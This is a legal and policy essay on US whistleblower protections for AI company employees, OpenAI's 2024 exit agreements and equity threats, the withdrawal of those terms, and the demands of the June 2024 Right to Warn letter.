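# The 2024 Right to Warn Letter and the Whistleblower Complaint over OpenAI's Confidentiality Agreements

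## What bound AI company employees in early 2024, and what the law protected

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, an open letter demanding a right to warn about the risks of the technology they were building. The month before, the public had learned that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was pressing departing staff to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. A complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, became public in July and alleged that OpenAI's contracts unlawfully restricted reports to regulators. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says the controversy over the contracts helped convince employees, commentators and lawmakers that existing law had gaps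 and that AI workers needed a dedicated law.

To follow that argument, readers need to know what AI company employees in early 2024 had typically signed, what they owned, and which statutes would have helped them if they spoke up.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a worker from revealing a company's non-public information. A researcher who has signed one may not publish the results of an internal safety test, but she may still tell a newspaper that she thinks the company's published safety policy is weak. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism relies only on public facts.

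Technology companies have legitimate reasons for NDAs. A competitor would pay a great deal for a developer's training methods or its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. But Bullock and Arnold's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a 2025 guide from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a company with no wish to silence anyone may still draft its NDA very broadly, just to be safe, and so deter whistleblowers. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. Judges have sometimes refused on that ground to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. But nobody can be sure of this in advance, and Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit may keep people quiet even when the company would lose. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues,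 2025) offers a little direct evidence, quoting one anonymous AI employee who believed that going to the government would have breached agreements they had signed. That is a single answer to an advocacy group's survey, so it shows that the fear exists but not how common it is.

Equity, a share in the company's value, adds a second kind of pressure. Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, which "vests", or becomes the employee's, in instalments as she completes set periods of work. An employee of a publicly traded company can sell her vested shares and end her financial ties to it. Shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, and the company's own contracts usually limit who may buy them. Holders have to wait for a stock-market listing, a takeover or a tender offer, which is a sale that the company arranges on terms it sets. OpenAI was a private company in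 early 2024. A researcher who resigned from such a company could spend years with much of her wealth in shares that only her former employer could turn into cash.

Unlike most employers, a private company with valuable equity keeps its leverage over people who leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

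### The parts of a whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report wrongdoing, whether by dismissal, demotion or other punishment. They protect a report only if it comes from the right kind of person, concerns the right kind of matter and goes to the right recipient. A report that meets all three conditions is called a "protected disclosure". How much the law then helps the worker depends on whether she can get her job back or receive compensation, and on how hard it is to prove why she lost the job.

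LawAI describes the standard whistleblowing case as an employee who notices that her employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. Some statutes also cover contractors, and some cover reports of dangers that break no rule.

Congress has passed whistleblower laws for private employees industry by industry, but never a general one. Wilson and colleagues list aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining among the industries with their own statutes. Railway workers also have one, which protects reports of hazardous conditions. AI workers had no such statute in early 2024, so they had to rely on California's general statute and on federal laws written for other purposes.

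### A dangerous model that breaks no law

LawAI illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. A company's internal tests show that a new model can, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its refusals), give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company decides to release it anyway. A researcher who worked on the tests wants to alert the government. Suppose she works in San Francisco for a private company, and no law forbids the release.

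An employee's first resort would be section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which LawAI considers the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) enacted the version in force in early 2024. The section forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It covers her even if reporting such information is part of her job, which matters for safety testers. It also covers her if she has not yet disclosed anything but her employer believes she may.

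These protections apply only if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a statute, or a breach of a rule or regulation. She does not have to prove the violation, but she has to have one in mind. The researcher is an employee and has picked a permitted recipient, but the section does not protect her warning because she is reporting a danger that, as far as she knows, breaks no law. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity, but for the same reason it would not protect her if she declined to work on the release.

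*Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a summary from the California Labor Commissioner's Office that employers must post, adds reports of unsafe working conditions to the list of protected matters. Such reports concern the health and safety of employees, and a model that endangers people outside the workplace is hard to describe as a workplace hazard.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a 2026 analysis, notes that section 1102.5 does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them for red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave. The section also does not clearly cover a person who first speaks up after resigning. Its one mention of former employment concerns employees who exercised their rights in an earlier job.

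Even an employee with a violation to report faced some risk. The employer could owe her a civil penalty of at most $10,000 per violation, about half of one percent of the equity Kokotajlo put at stake. She could also sue, and a court could award her legal fees if she won. A neighbouring section, 98.6, provided for reinstatement and lost wages. From 2024 it also presumed retaliation if the employer acted against her within 90 days of the protected report, though the employer could rebut this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), an analysis of the bill before its passage, adds that in whistleblower cases the employer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless. These rules put the worker in a strong position on paper, but the analysis also cites a figure from the bill's author that the Labor Commissioner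 had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation complaints in the latest report. That suggests winning was not routine, although the figure covers complaints of many kinds and predates the 90-day presumption, so it is weak evidence of how an AI researcher would have fared.

Judges have created some protection outside the statutes. Wilson and colleagues count forty-four states with a "public policy exception", which bars employers from dismissing someone for a reason that offends the public interest. They also report that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, so the exception would not help a researcher warning about conduct that violates no statute.

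### Securities law, trade secrets and group complaints

Two federal statutes, both passed after financial scandals, protect people who report fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. According to Wilson and colleagues, it forbids retaliation against those who tell a supervisor or the government about suspected securities violations, shareholder fraud, bank fraud, or mail and wire fraud. The Act mainly concerns publicly traded companies, so Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* treats it as possible protection for staff of listed companies with AI products. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but OpenAI was not listed. Unlike section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley bars any agreement or condition of employment from waiving the rights it grants. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or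 policy" that prevents reporting. The bill that became California's SB 53 used the same words, and LawAI doubts that they cover an individual NDA that is not part of a wider company policy.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects people who report financial misconduct to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. People whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action can also claim a reward. Bullock and Arnold put the SEC's awards at more than $2.2 billion since its programme began. The July 2024 complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies from using contracts to obstruct reports to the SEC.

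Neither Act protects a researcher who reports only that a model is dangerous. The researcher would have to tie the danger to financial misconduct, for example by reporting that the company had promised its investors it would never release a model with this capability and then did so. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company makes no public safety commitments, its employees have nothing to call a misrepresentation, so the more careless developer would be harder to report.

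Her evidence may also contain trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because the company keeps it secret. Since 2016, Title 18 of the U.S. Code has granted immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee about confidential information, or lose some of what they could otherwise recover from that employee in court. The same rule applies to contracts with contractors and consultants.

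The researcher suspects no violation, so a confidential report to a federal biosecurity official would not qualify. Asking a lawyer whether the release breaks any law looks safer, since that is arguably an investigation. She may also have no trade secret to reveal. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret, even where the testing method is. Her NDA would cover the finding either way.

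Even for an employee who suspects a crime, the immunity covers only liability under trade secret law and does not prohibit dismissal. For protection against dismissal, the employee would have to rely on section 1102.5, which does not apply to an employer's action against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. An employer could therefore argue that it dismissed the employee for disclosing the secret, not for reporting the crime. A court might not accept that argument, but an employee deciding whether to speak would have to consider the risk.

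The federal National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees, though not supervisors, who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", even if their employer has broken no law. Their action must concern their own situation at work, which mostly means pay and working conditions. Researchers who jointly complained that their NDAs were too broad, or that managers punished people who raised concerns, would have a fair claim. They would have a much weaker one if they wrote a joint letter about the danger of a bioweapon to the public.

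Small changes in the facts change the outcome a good deal:

| What the researcher reports, and to whom | Protection in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| To her manager or a federal agency: the model could help with an attack, though its release is legal | None under section 1102.5 |
| To the same people: the company broke a safety regulation during the tests | Section 1102.5, if she has reasonable cause to believe it |
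| To the SEC: the company misled investors about the danger | Dodd-Frank, and section 1102.5 as well |
| To her manager at a publicly traded company: the same deception of investors | Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 |
| To a journalist: any of the above | None under these whistleblower statutes |
| With colleagues, to management: staff fear punishment for raising safety concerns | Probably the National Labor Relations Act, unless she is a supervisor |

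The first two rows are harder to tell apart in practice than they look. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds its model capable of devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and publicly misstates the test results. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in that after a disaster. Until then, they consider the illegality "highly uncertain" and doubt that an employee fired for reporting it confidentially would have any legal recourse.

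### Whether the law should stop at illegality

There are good reasons to limit what employees may disclose. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring people who knew them, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability might also help someone reproduce it.

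But these objections concern telling competitors and the public. They have much less force against a confidential report to a government office, which is all the researcher in the example wants to make. Wilson and colleagues add that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets. Lawmakers elsewhere had already gone further than California. Federal civil servants could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without naming a broken law, and LawAI's 2026 analysis cites New York as a state that protected similar reports by private workers, including contractors.

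Bullock and Arnold's main argument for such a standard is that laws are slow to address new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, it was unclear whether it was legal, and the courts did not settle the question for its successors until 2005. Employees who must wait for the law to become clear before they report a danger may not be able to report it until after the harm has occurred.

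They expect that even the broader standard would probably not protect fears of "highly speculative future harms." A tester with results showing that a model gives real help with a bioweapon could probably meet it. Protection would have been much harder to get, in New York as well as in San Francisco, for a colleague who believed, without test results, that the company was on course to build something it could not control.

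## OpenAI's exit agreements and their withdrawal, May 2024

Until May 2024, an employee who resigned from OpenAI had to sign another contract to keep the equity she had already earned. The public learned about this on 17 May, when the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and reproduced several of them. The documents show fairly clearly what OpenAI had the power to do to a former employee, but most of the evidence on whether it ever used that power comes from OpenAI.

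### What a departing employee signed

One of the sets of papers that Vox published, OpenAI (2024), begins with a letter accepting an employee's resignation. Most of the letter covers routine matters such as her last pay, her health insurance and the return of her laptop. One sentence requires her to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", meaning her vested equity.

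The release was a separate contract, called the exit agreement. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and employers usually pay severance in exchange. OpenAI offered no severance. Employees who signed received only the right to keep their vested units, and they had to promise much more than not to sue.

She gave up every claim against OpenAI that the law allowed her to waive, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. She also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its officers, its investors or its staff to any third party. The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements, so Piper describes it as a lifelong ban on criticism. The wording is a little narrower. It covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", though few people with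 a million dollars at stake would want to argue over whether a critical blog post met that test.

The confidentiality clause covered much more than trade secrets. Its examples of proprietary information include policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies".

The employee also had to keep the terms of the exit agreement secret "now and forever". She could show them to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if her husband then told a friend. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. The text of this version covers only the terms, but Vox published three versions, and employees may not all have signed the same one. Either way, people who had signed could not safely warn colleagues thinking of leaving or candidates thinking of joining.

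The employee could still give information to state and federal agencies and take part in their investigations, but she waived her right to any money that resulted. That waiver matters for the July complaint to the SEC. She could also disclose sexual harassment, and she kept her rights under the National Labor Relations Act to act with colleagues. Nothing in the agreement allowed her to tell a journalist or the public that OpenAI was being careless.

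Even after she signed, OpenAI could demand her equity units back, along with damages and its legal costs, if she broke one of her promises. A private arbitrator would decide most disputes, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

The letter gave the departing employee 60 days, but the exit agreement became void if she did not sign it within seven. After that, she could sign only if OpenAI offered the agreement again. Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases it reviewed. One employee asked for another week and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". The contract also had the employee acknowledge that she "has been advised to consult with legal counsel", though a week is little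 time to find a lawyer who understands an unusual equity scheme and get an opinion.

Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law about these practices. One, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

### The power to cancel units or block their sale

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract that governed the equity, gave the company its authority for the threat. Aestas was a holding company for the equity. Employees held their units through a related management company, and the agreement's rules applied to them much as if they were direct members. By default, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

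Under section 7.5(c), a departing member had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If she did not, her units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" as of the day she left, and she would have to return any distributions she had received on them since then.

An employee who read this clause when she joined would probably have expected to waive some lawsuits. It describes a release of claims against the holding company and its other members, and does not mention criticism. It also bars the company from using the release to reduce a former member's rights over anything that happens after she leaves, which fits a release meant to settle past claims better than one meant to restrict her speech for life. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI could argue that this let it add whatever terms it liked. The employee's reading seems stronger,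 but to test it she would have had to refuse to sign and then fight over the equity.

Section 7.5(d) also let OpenAI cancel vested units at its "sole and absolute discretion", but only those of members it had removed on certain grounds. This power was narrower than Vox reported, since Vox described it as covering any employee whom the company terminated. Two of the grounds were technical, such as having too many beneficial owners. The third was much broader, covering members removed for "Cause" and members whose continued membership the company decided in good faith would be "materially adverse" to its interests. OpenAI could have tried to use this third ground against a damaging critic. Disclosing confidential information was a ground for removing a member but not for cancelling her units.

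OpenAI could also buy out a former employee's units at any time, with or without her consent, at "Fair Market Value". She would get cash but lose any later growth in their value.

The most useful power was probably control over sales. Members could not transfer units without the company's consent, and section 7.9 let the manager, another OpenAI entity, set the timing and price of each tender offer and decide who could take part and how many units they could sell.

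OpenAI turned to its power over who could sell equity when the threat to cancel that equity failed. Vox describes a former employee who declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then warned him in new documents that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This threat was harder to fight in court because the equity agreement plainly let the manager choose who could sell. As Vox points out, OpenAI could exclude someone from every sale and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

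### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, according to Time magazine. He had left by mid-April 2024, and wrote that he did so because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

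Kokotajlo explained what this had cost him on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, after a user called simeon_c proposed that funders reward him. He wrote that it was unclear how to value the equity, but that it "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". In reply to a reader's question, he confirmed that he meant 85% of what the family would have had, not of what it still had.

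*Time* values the equity at about $2 million, and the 2026 account by Sayidali and colleagues gives "nearly $2 million". If that figure and Kokotajlo's percentage are both right, everything else his family owned was worth at most about $350,000. These are estimates, because the units had no market price.

Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI in future, that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that he was "a bit scared of media attention". He was also still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. He therefore expected that giving up his $2 million would leave him free to express opinions about the company, based mostly on public information, and to say why he had lost the money.

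Other participants in the discussion disagreed about how to help people in his position. Compensation would encourage future employees to refuse to sign, but one participant thought it might be better to pay for a lawsuit, because courts seemed unlikely to enforce the threat to vested equity and a precedent would also help former employees who had never heard of the fund. Another at first assumed that Kokotajlo had lost only unvested equity, as people normally do when they quit, and later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

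He probably kept the units. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity, including that of people who had not signed, and his 60 days may not have run out by then. It is therefore more accurate to say that he risked the units than that he gave them up, but when he refused to sign, he had no promise from OpenAI that he would keep them, and he believed the money was gone.

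### The withdrawal, 17 to 23 May

Vox published Piper's first report on a Friday, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems much smarter than humans, had both resigned that week. People had been wondering why former employees said so little, and the report offered an explanation. After it came out, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

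On Saturday 18 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him to have it fixed. Former employees would therefore have had to approach Altman individually to be released from restrictions on criticising him.

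OpenAI may well never have cancelled a unit, and Vox reported no case in which it had. But Vox also reported that most former employees gave in under the pressure, so OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat against them.

The second report appeared on Wednesday 22 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) recounts that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting that day. By that evening OpenAI had given Vox a fuller statement, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

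OpenAI sent the notice to former employees on Thursday 23 May. In a copy seen by CNBC, the company acknowledged that the recipient "may have been informed" that she had to sign to keep her units. It said it would not cancel them whether or not she had signed, and would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) reports that Andrew Carr, a former employee, posted the full notice on X.

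The number of former employees covered by the exception for mutual clauses is hard to estimate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered "a majority" of past employees but gives no number for the rest. In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the employee, so if OpenAI had dropped the whole clause, the employee would have lost that protection. Senior employees are the most likely to have negotiated mutual clauses, and their criticism would also carry the most weight.

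### Who knew about the clauses

In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he added. But Kwon, then general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the 2024 letter that made vested units conditional on a release. Vox reported that Lightcap signed the exit agreement. Altman signed the 2023 equity agreement in three places, once for the manager and twice on behalf of the members, for whom an OpenAI entity acted as attorney-in-fact.

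Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Business Insider reported more cautiously that the new story cast doubt on his claim. Piper found it hard to understand how the executives could have signed such papers without realising what was in them.

Some of the signatures are stronger evidence than others. The equity agreement has more than fifty dense pages, the 60-day clause is on page 51, and chief executives often sign such documents on their lawyers' advice without reading every page. Altman's signature proves only that he could have known about the clause. It is also unclear whether he was denying knowledge of the clause itself or of how OpenAI staff were using it, which his signature would not show. But OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the documents, even though a simple explanation would have helped him.

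Kwon's position is more difficult because the letter he signed is short and states the condition in plain English, and checking such documents was the general counsel's job. The first numbered paragraph of the exit agreement that bore Lightcap's name offered the employee nothing except her own vested equity. Perhaps both men signed as a matter of routine, though that would be an embarrassing explanation.

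### What remained in force

OpenAI promised in a notice not to enforce some terms of its exit agreement, which is weaker than amending the agreement. The agreement can be amended only in "a writing signed by the Parties", so a notice from OpenAI alone did not amend it. If OpenAI had later sued a former employee for disparagement, the notice would have given her a strong defence. But under the agreement, waiving one term does not waive the others, and the notice, as the press reported it, did not restore the legal claims that people had given up when they signed.

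The withdrawal also did not lift former employees' duties of confidentiality. These came from both the exit agreement and the agreement employees had signed on joining, so they also bound Kokotajlo. A former safety tester could now write that OpenAI was releasing models too quickly, but arguably could not say how few people had worked on the tests, because "staffing" was proprietary information. One participant in the simeon_c discussion had met many people who felt constrained by NDAs even without a non-disparagement clause, and who shared almost nothing about the company because they were unsure what the law allowed. The Right to Warn letter addressed this problem in June.

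OpenAI's promises covered its powers over equity unevenly:

| Power over a former employee's units | What OpenAI said about it in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancel them if she did not sign a release within 60 days | Never used, and never would be |
| Take them back if she signed and then broke the agreement | Fell under the general promise never to take away vested equity |
| Cancel them after removing her on one of the listed grounds | Fell under the same general promise |
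| Buy them back at fair market value without her consent | Not mentioned in the statements that the press reported |
| Exclude her from tender offers | Former employees had "historically" been eligible, and OpenAI did not expect that to change |

The last row mattered most to anyone who still held units. In February 2024 employees had sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used, or planned to use, exclusion from these sales as a threat, the spokesperson answered that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That did not address the worry that OpenAI might exclude people for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company. Piper urged OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone for either reason, and as of her second report it had not done so.

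## The Right to Warn letter, June 2024

OpenAI's notice of 23 May left most former employees free to criticise the company, but only using information that was already public. On 4 June, thirteen people called for broader freedom to speak in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter posted on a dedicated website. They asked AI companies to let staff take concerns about risk to outsiders and, in some circumstances, publish confidential information without punishment.

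### Who signed and how they organised

Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Five former OpenAI employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories from Google DeepMind were Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic, a rival developer. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computer science's highest award, endorsed the letter, as did the AI scientist Stuart Russell.

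Nobody who still worked at OpenAI signed by name. Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose, who broke the story in the *New York Times* that day, that the current employees feared retaliation. Their anonymity shows that they expected retaliation, but OpenAI might not have retaliated, and the four were a very small part of its staff. Nanda was the only current employee of any company to use his name. He wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either employer, and that he signed partly to make clear the letter was not just about OpenAI.

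Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the group. AIWI, an organisation concerned with AI whistleblowing, traces it to conversations that began after Kokotajlo's public statement. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike did not sign, but Roose reported that their resignations in May pushed other former employees to speak out. Kokotajlo had just left OpenAI in protest, while Ziegler had worked there from 2018 to 2021, on techniques that later made ChatGPT successful. Ziegler told the Associated Press (carried by Newsday) that he had not been afraid to speak up internally in those years, but worried that commercial competition had since made OpenAI and its rivals more likely to disregard the risks. Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024) names Saunders among the letter's writers. He had spent three years on the team trying to make AI systems behave as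 intended, and left in February.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented members of the group for free. In an article for CNN, he urged companies to adopt the letter's principles. A week later he told Gazetteer SF that he had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients, five more than when he wrote the article, and that he was considering "every legal option", including a lawsuit. Seven former OpenAI employees had signed the letter, so at least eight of his clients had not. That suggests the worry extended beyond the signatories, although these clients may not have agreed with all of the letter's demands.

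### The argument

The signatories began with risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to loss of control over AI systems and human extinction, and pointed out that the companies themselves had acknowledged such risks. TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* quotes one of the statements they linked to, in which Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that the consequences of building highly competent systems with conflicting goals "could be dire".

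Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies know much that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are.
2. They have weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so nobody should rely on all of them to share it voluntarily.
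3. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, hardly anyone except their present and past staff can hold them to account on the public's behalf.
4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks are unregulated, and some employees reasonably fear retaliation.
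5. Companies should therefore commit to letting employees raise these concerns, and to not punishing them for it.

The letter's point about whistleblower law is well founded. California's general whistleblower statute would not have protected a researcher who reported that her company was about to legally release a dangerous model. The claim that companies' disclosure duties were weak is more debatable, since President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to tell the Department of Commerce about their development and safety-testing plans. But companies write these disclosures themselves, and their employees are the most likely to notice omissions.

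The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could replace oversight. They presumably had in mind arrangements like OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days. Saunders (2024) attached the letter to his Senate testimony in September 2024, in which he said he had resigned because he no longer believed that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves.

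If companies won't reliably share information voluntarily, as the letter argues, it is unclear why anyone should trust them to keep a voluntary promise not to retaliate. The letter's premises seem to support a law at least as well as a pledge, and Roose reported that the group also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry.

Hilton gave the best reason for wanting the pledge anyway. He observed that voluntary public commitments were the main assurance AI companies offered about safety, and that outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies were keeping them. A promise not to retaliate is easier to check, because an employee knows if the company sues her for talking about its safety tests, whereas the public cannot see whether those tests were rushed. If companies kept this promise, outsiders would have a better chance of finding out whether they kept the others.

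The emphasis on contracts may leave out part of the problem. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI testing organisation METR, listed confidentiality agreements first among the biggest pressures against criticising AI companies, and the companies' informal powers second. Even without a contract, a company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Barnes also recalled that financial penalties for disparagement had never affected her own decisions. That is one person's experience, and she had sold her OpenAI equity the year before. Still, a company could rewrite all its contracts and have staff who kept quiet for the reasons she described.

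### The four demands

The signatories wanted companies to stop making or enforcing any agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", and to stop punishing such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had already promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. This demand would have applied the same rule to every advanced AI company. "Hindering" is also broad enough to cover excluding a critic from a tender offer, which OpenAI had not ruled out. The letter accepts that companies may protect their trade secrets and does not call for an end to non-disclosure agreements, although Roose wrote that the group was calling for one.

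They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" that current and former employees could use to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They did not name an organisation or explain "verifiably", which most naturally means that an employee should be able to confirm, without trusting her employer, that nobody can trace the report to her. This standard is hard to meet because, although software can hide who sent a message, a detailed report about a test that only five people ran leaves the company with five suspects. The United States also had no regulator dedicated to frontier AI in 2024, so much would have depended on the unnamed independent organisation.

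The letter also demanded "a culture of open criticism", in which employees could take their concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property were "appropriately protected". Of the four demands, this one might have changed the most in practice, although it sounds the vaguest. OpenAI's confidentiality terms covered things like staffing and internal policies. If the company could keep only its intellectual property secret, a former safety tester could probably tell a journalist how few people had worked on the tests.

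How much she gained would depend on what counts as a trade secret. The federal definition is broad and can cover any form of business, technical or scientific information, including methods and processes, according to the law firm Troutman (2019). A company could argue that even its staffing numbers are a trade secret, because rivals could use them to work out where it is investing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal article, suggests whistleblowing as a way around the secrecy that intellectual property law creates in AI, but a pledge with a broadly worded exception for intellectual property might leave much of that secrecy in place.

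Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once a company had an adequate anonymous process for reaching all three recipients, its employees should use it before going public. Until then, employees should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

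### When an employee could go public

By the letter's standard, employees of the leading companies could have gone public immediately. OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline", and Anthropic had one for reports that it was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own published safety rules. People at the two companies described these as internal channels and mentioned no route to a regulator or an independent body.

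This was partly a bargaining position. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Saunders and Ziegler as saying they wanted companies to create a reporting procedure that people would actually use. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI, at least, was unlikely to create one unless it faced consequences for not doing so. Under the letter's terms, a company that feared leaks could greatly reduce the risk by creating a proper reporting channel.

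That explains only why employees should be free to speak *before* a channel exists. Suppose the company has built one, and a tester uses it to report that a new model gives real help with making a biological weapon. If the board reads her report, asks another team, which disagrees with her, and then approves the release, has the process failed?

If "failed" means that nobody properly considered the report, the process has not failed, and the tester has to stay silent even if the board has made a terrible mistake. If it means that the danger remains, the process has failed, and any employee who loses an internal argument about risk may publish. The signatories did not choose between these readings, set a deadline for the board's reply, or say who should decide whether the process had worked. In practice the tester would have to decide for herself, at the risk of her career, and would find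 out later whether her employer agreed.

One way to fix the demand would be to let the independent organisation decide whether the board had answered the tester's concern. It could review the evidence in confidence, then either tell her that the board had answered it or announce that the board had not, without publishing the details. The organisation would need technical staff and access to the company's test results, which is a lot to expect of a body that nobody had yet identified. This still seems better than leaving the decision to the two sides of the dispute.

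The signatories were also less careful about secrets in their demand about confidential information than elsewhere. That demand prohibits only *unnecessary* disclosure, without the exception for trade secrets that they attached to the demand for open criticism. They did not distinguish information that would help a competitor from information that would help a terrorist.

In many cases the rule about necessity would be enough. An employee can warn that a model gives instructions for making a weapon without publishing the instructions. She can also say that the company released the model before it had finished testing, which reveals hardly any confidential information. But if the company denies it, her only proof may be the test records, which could contain exactly the material she shouldn't publish. The more dangerous her evidence is, the more she needs someone trustworthy to read it in private,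 so the demand about confidential information works tolerably only if the company has also met the demand for an anonymous process.

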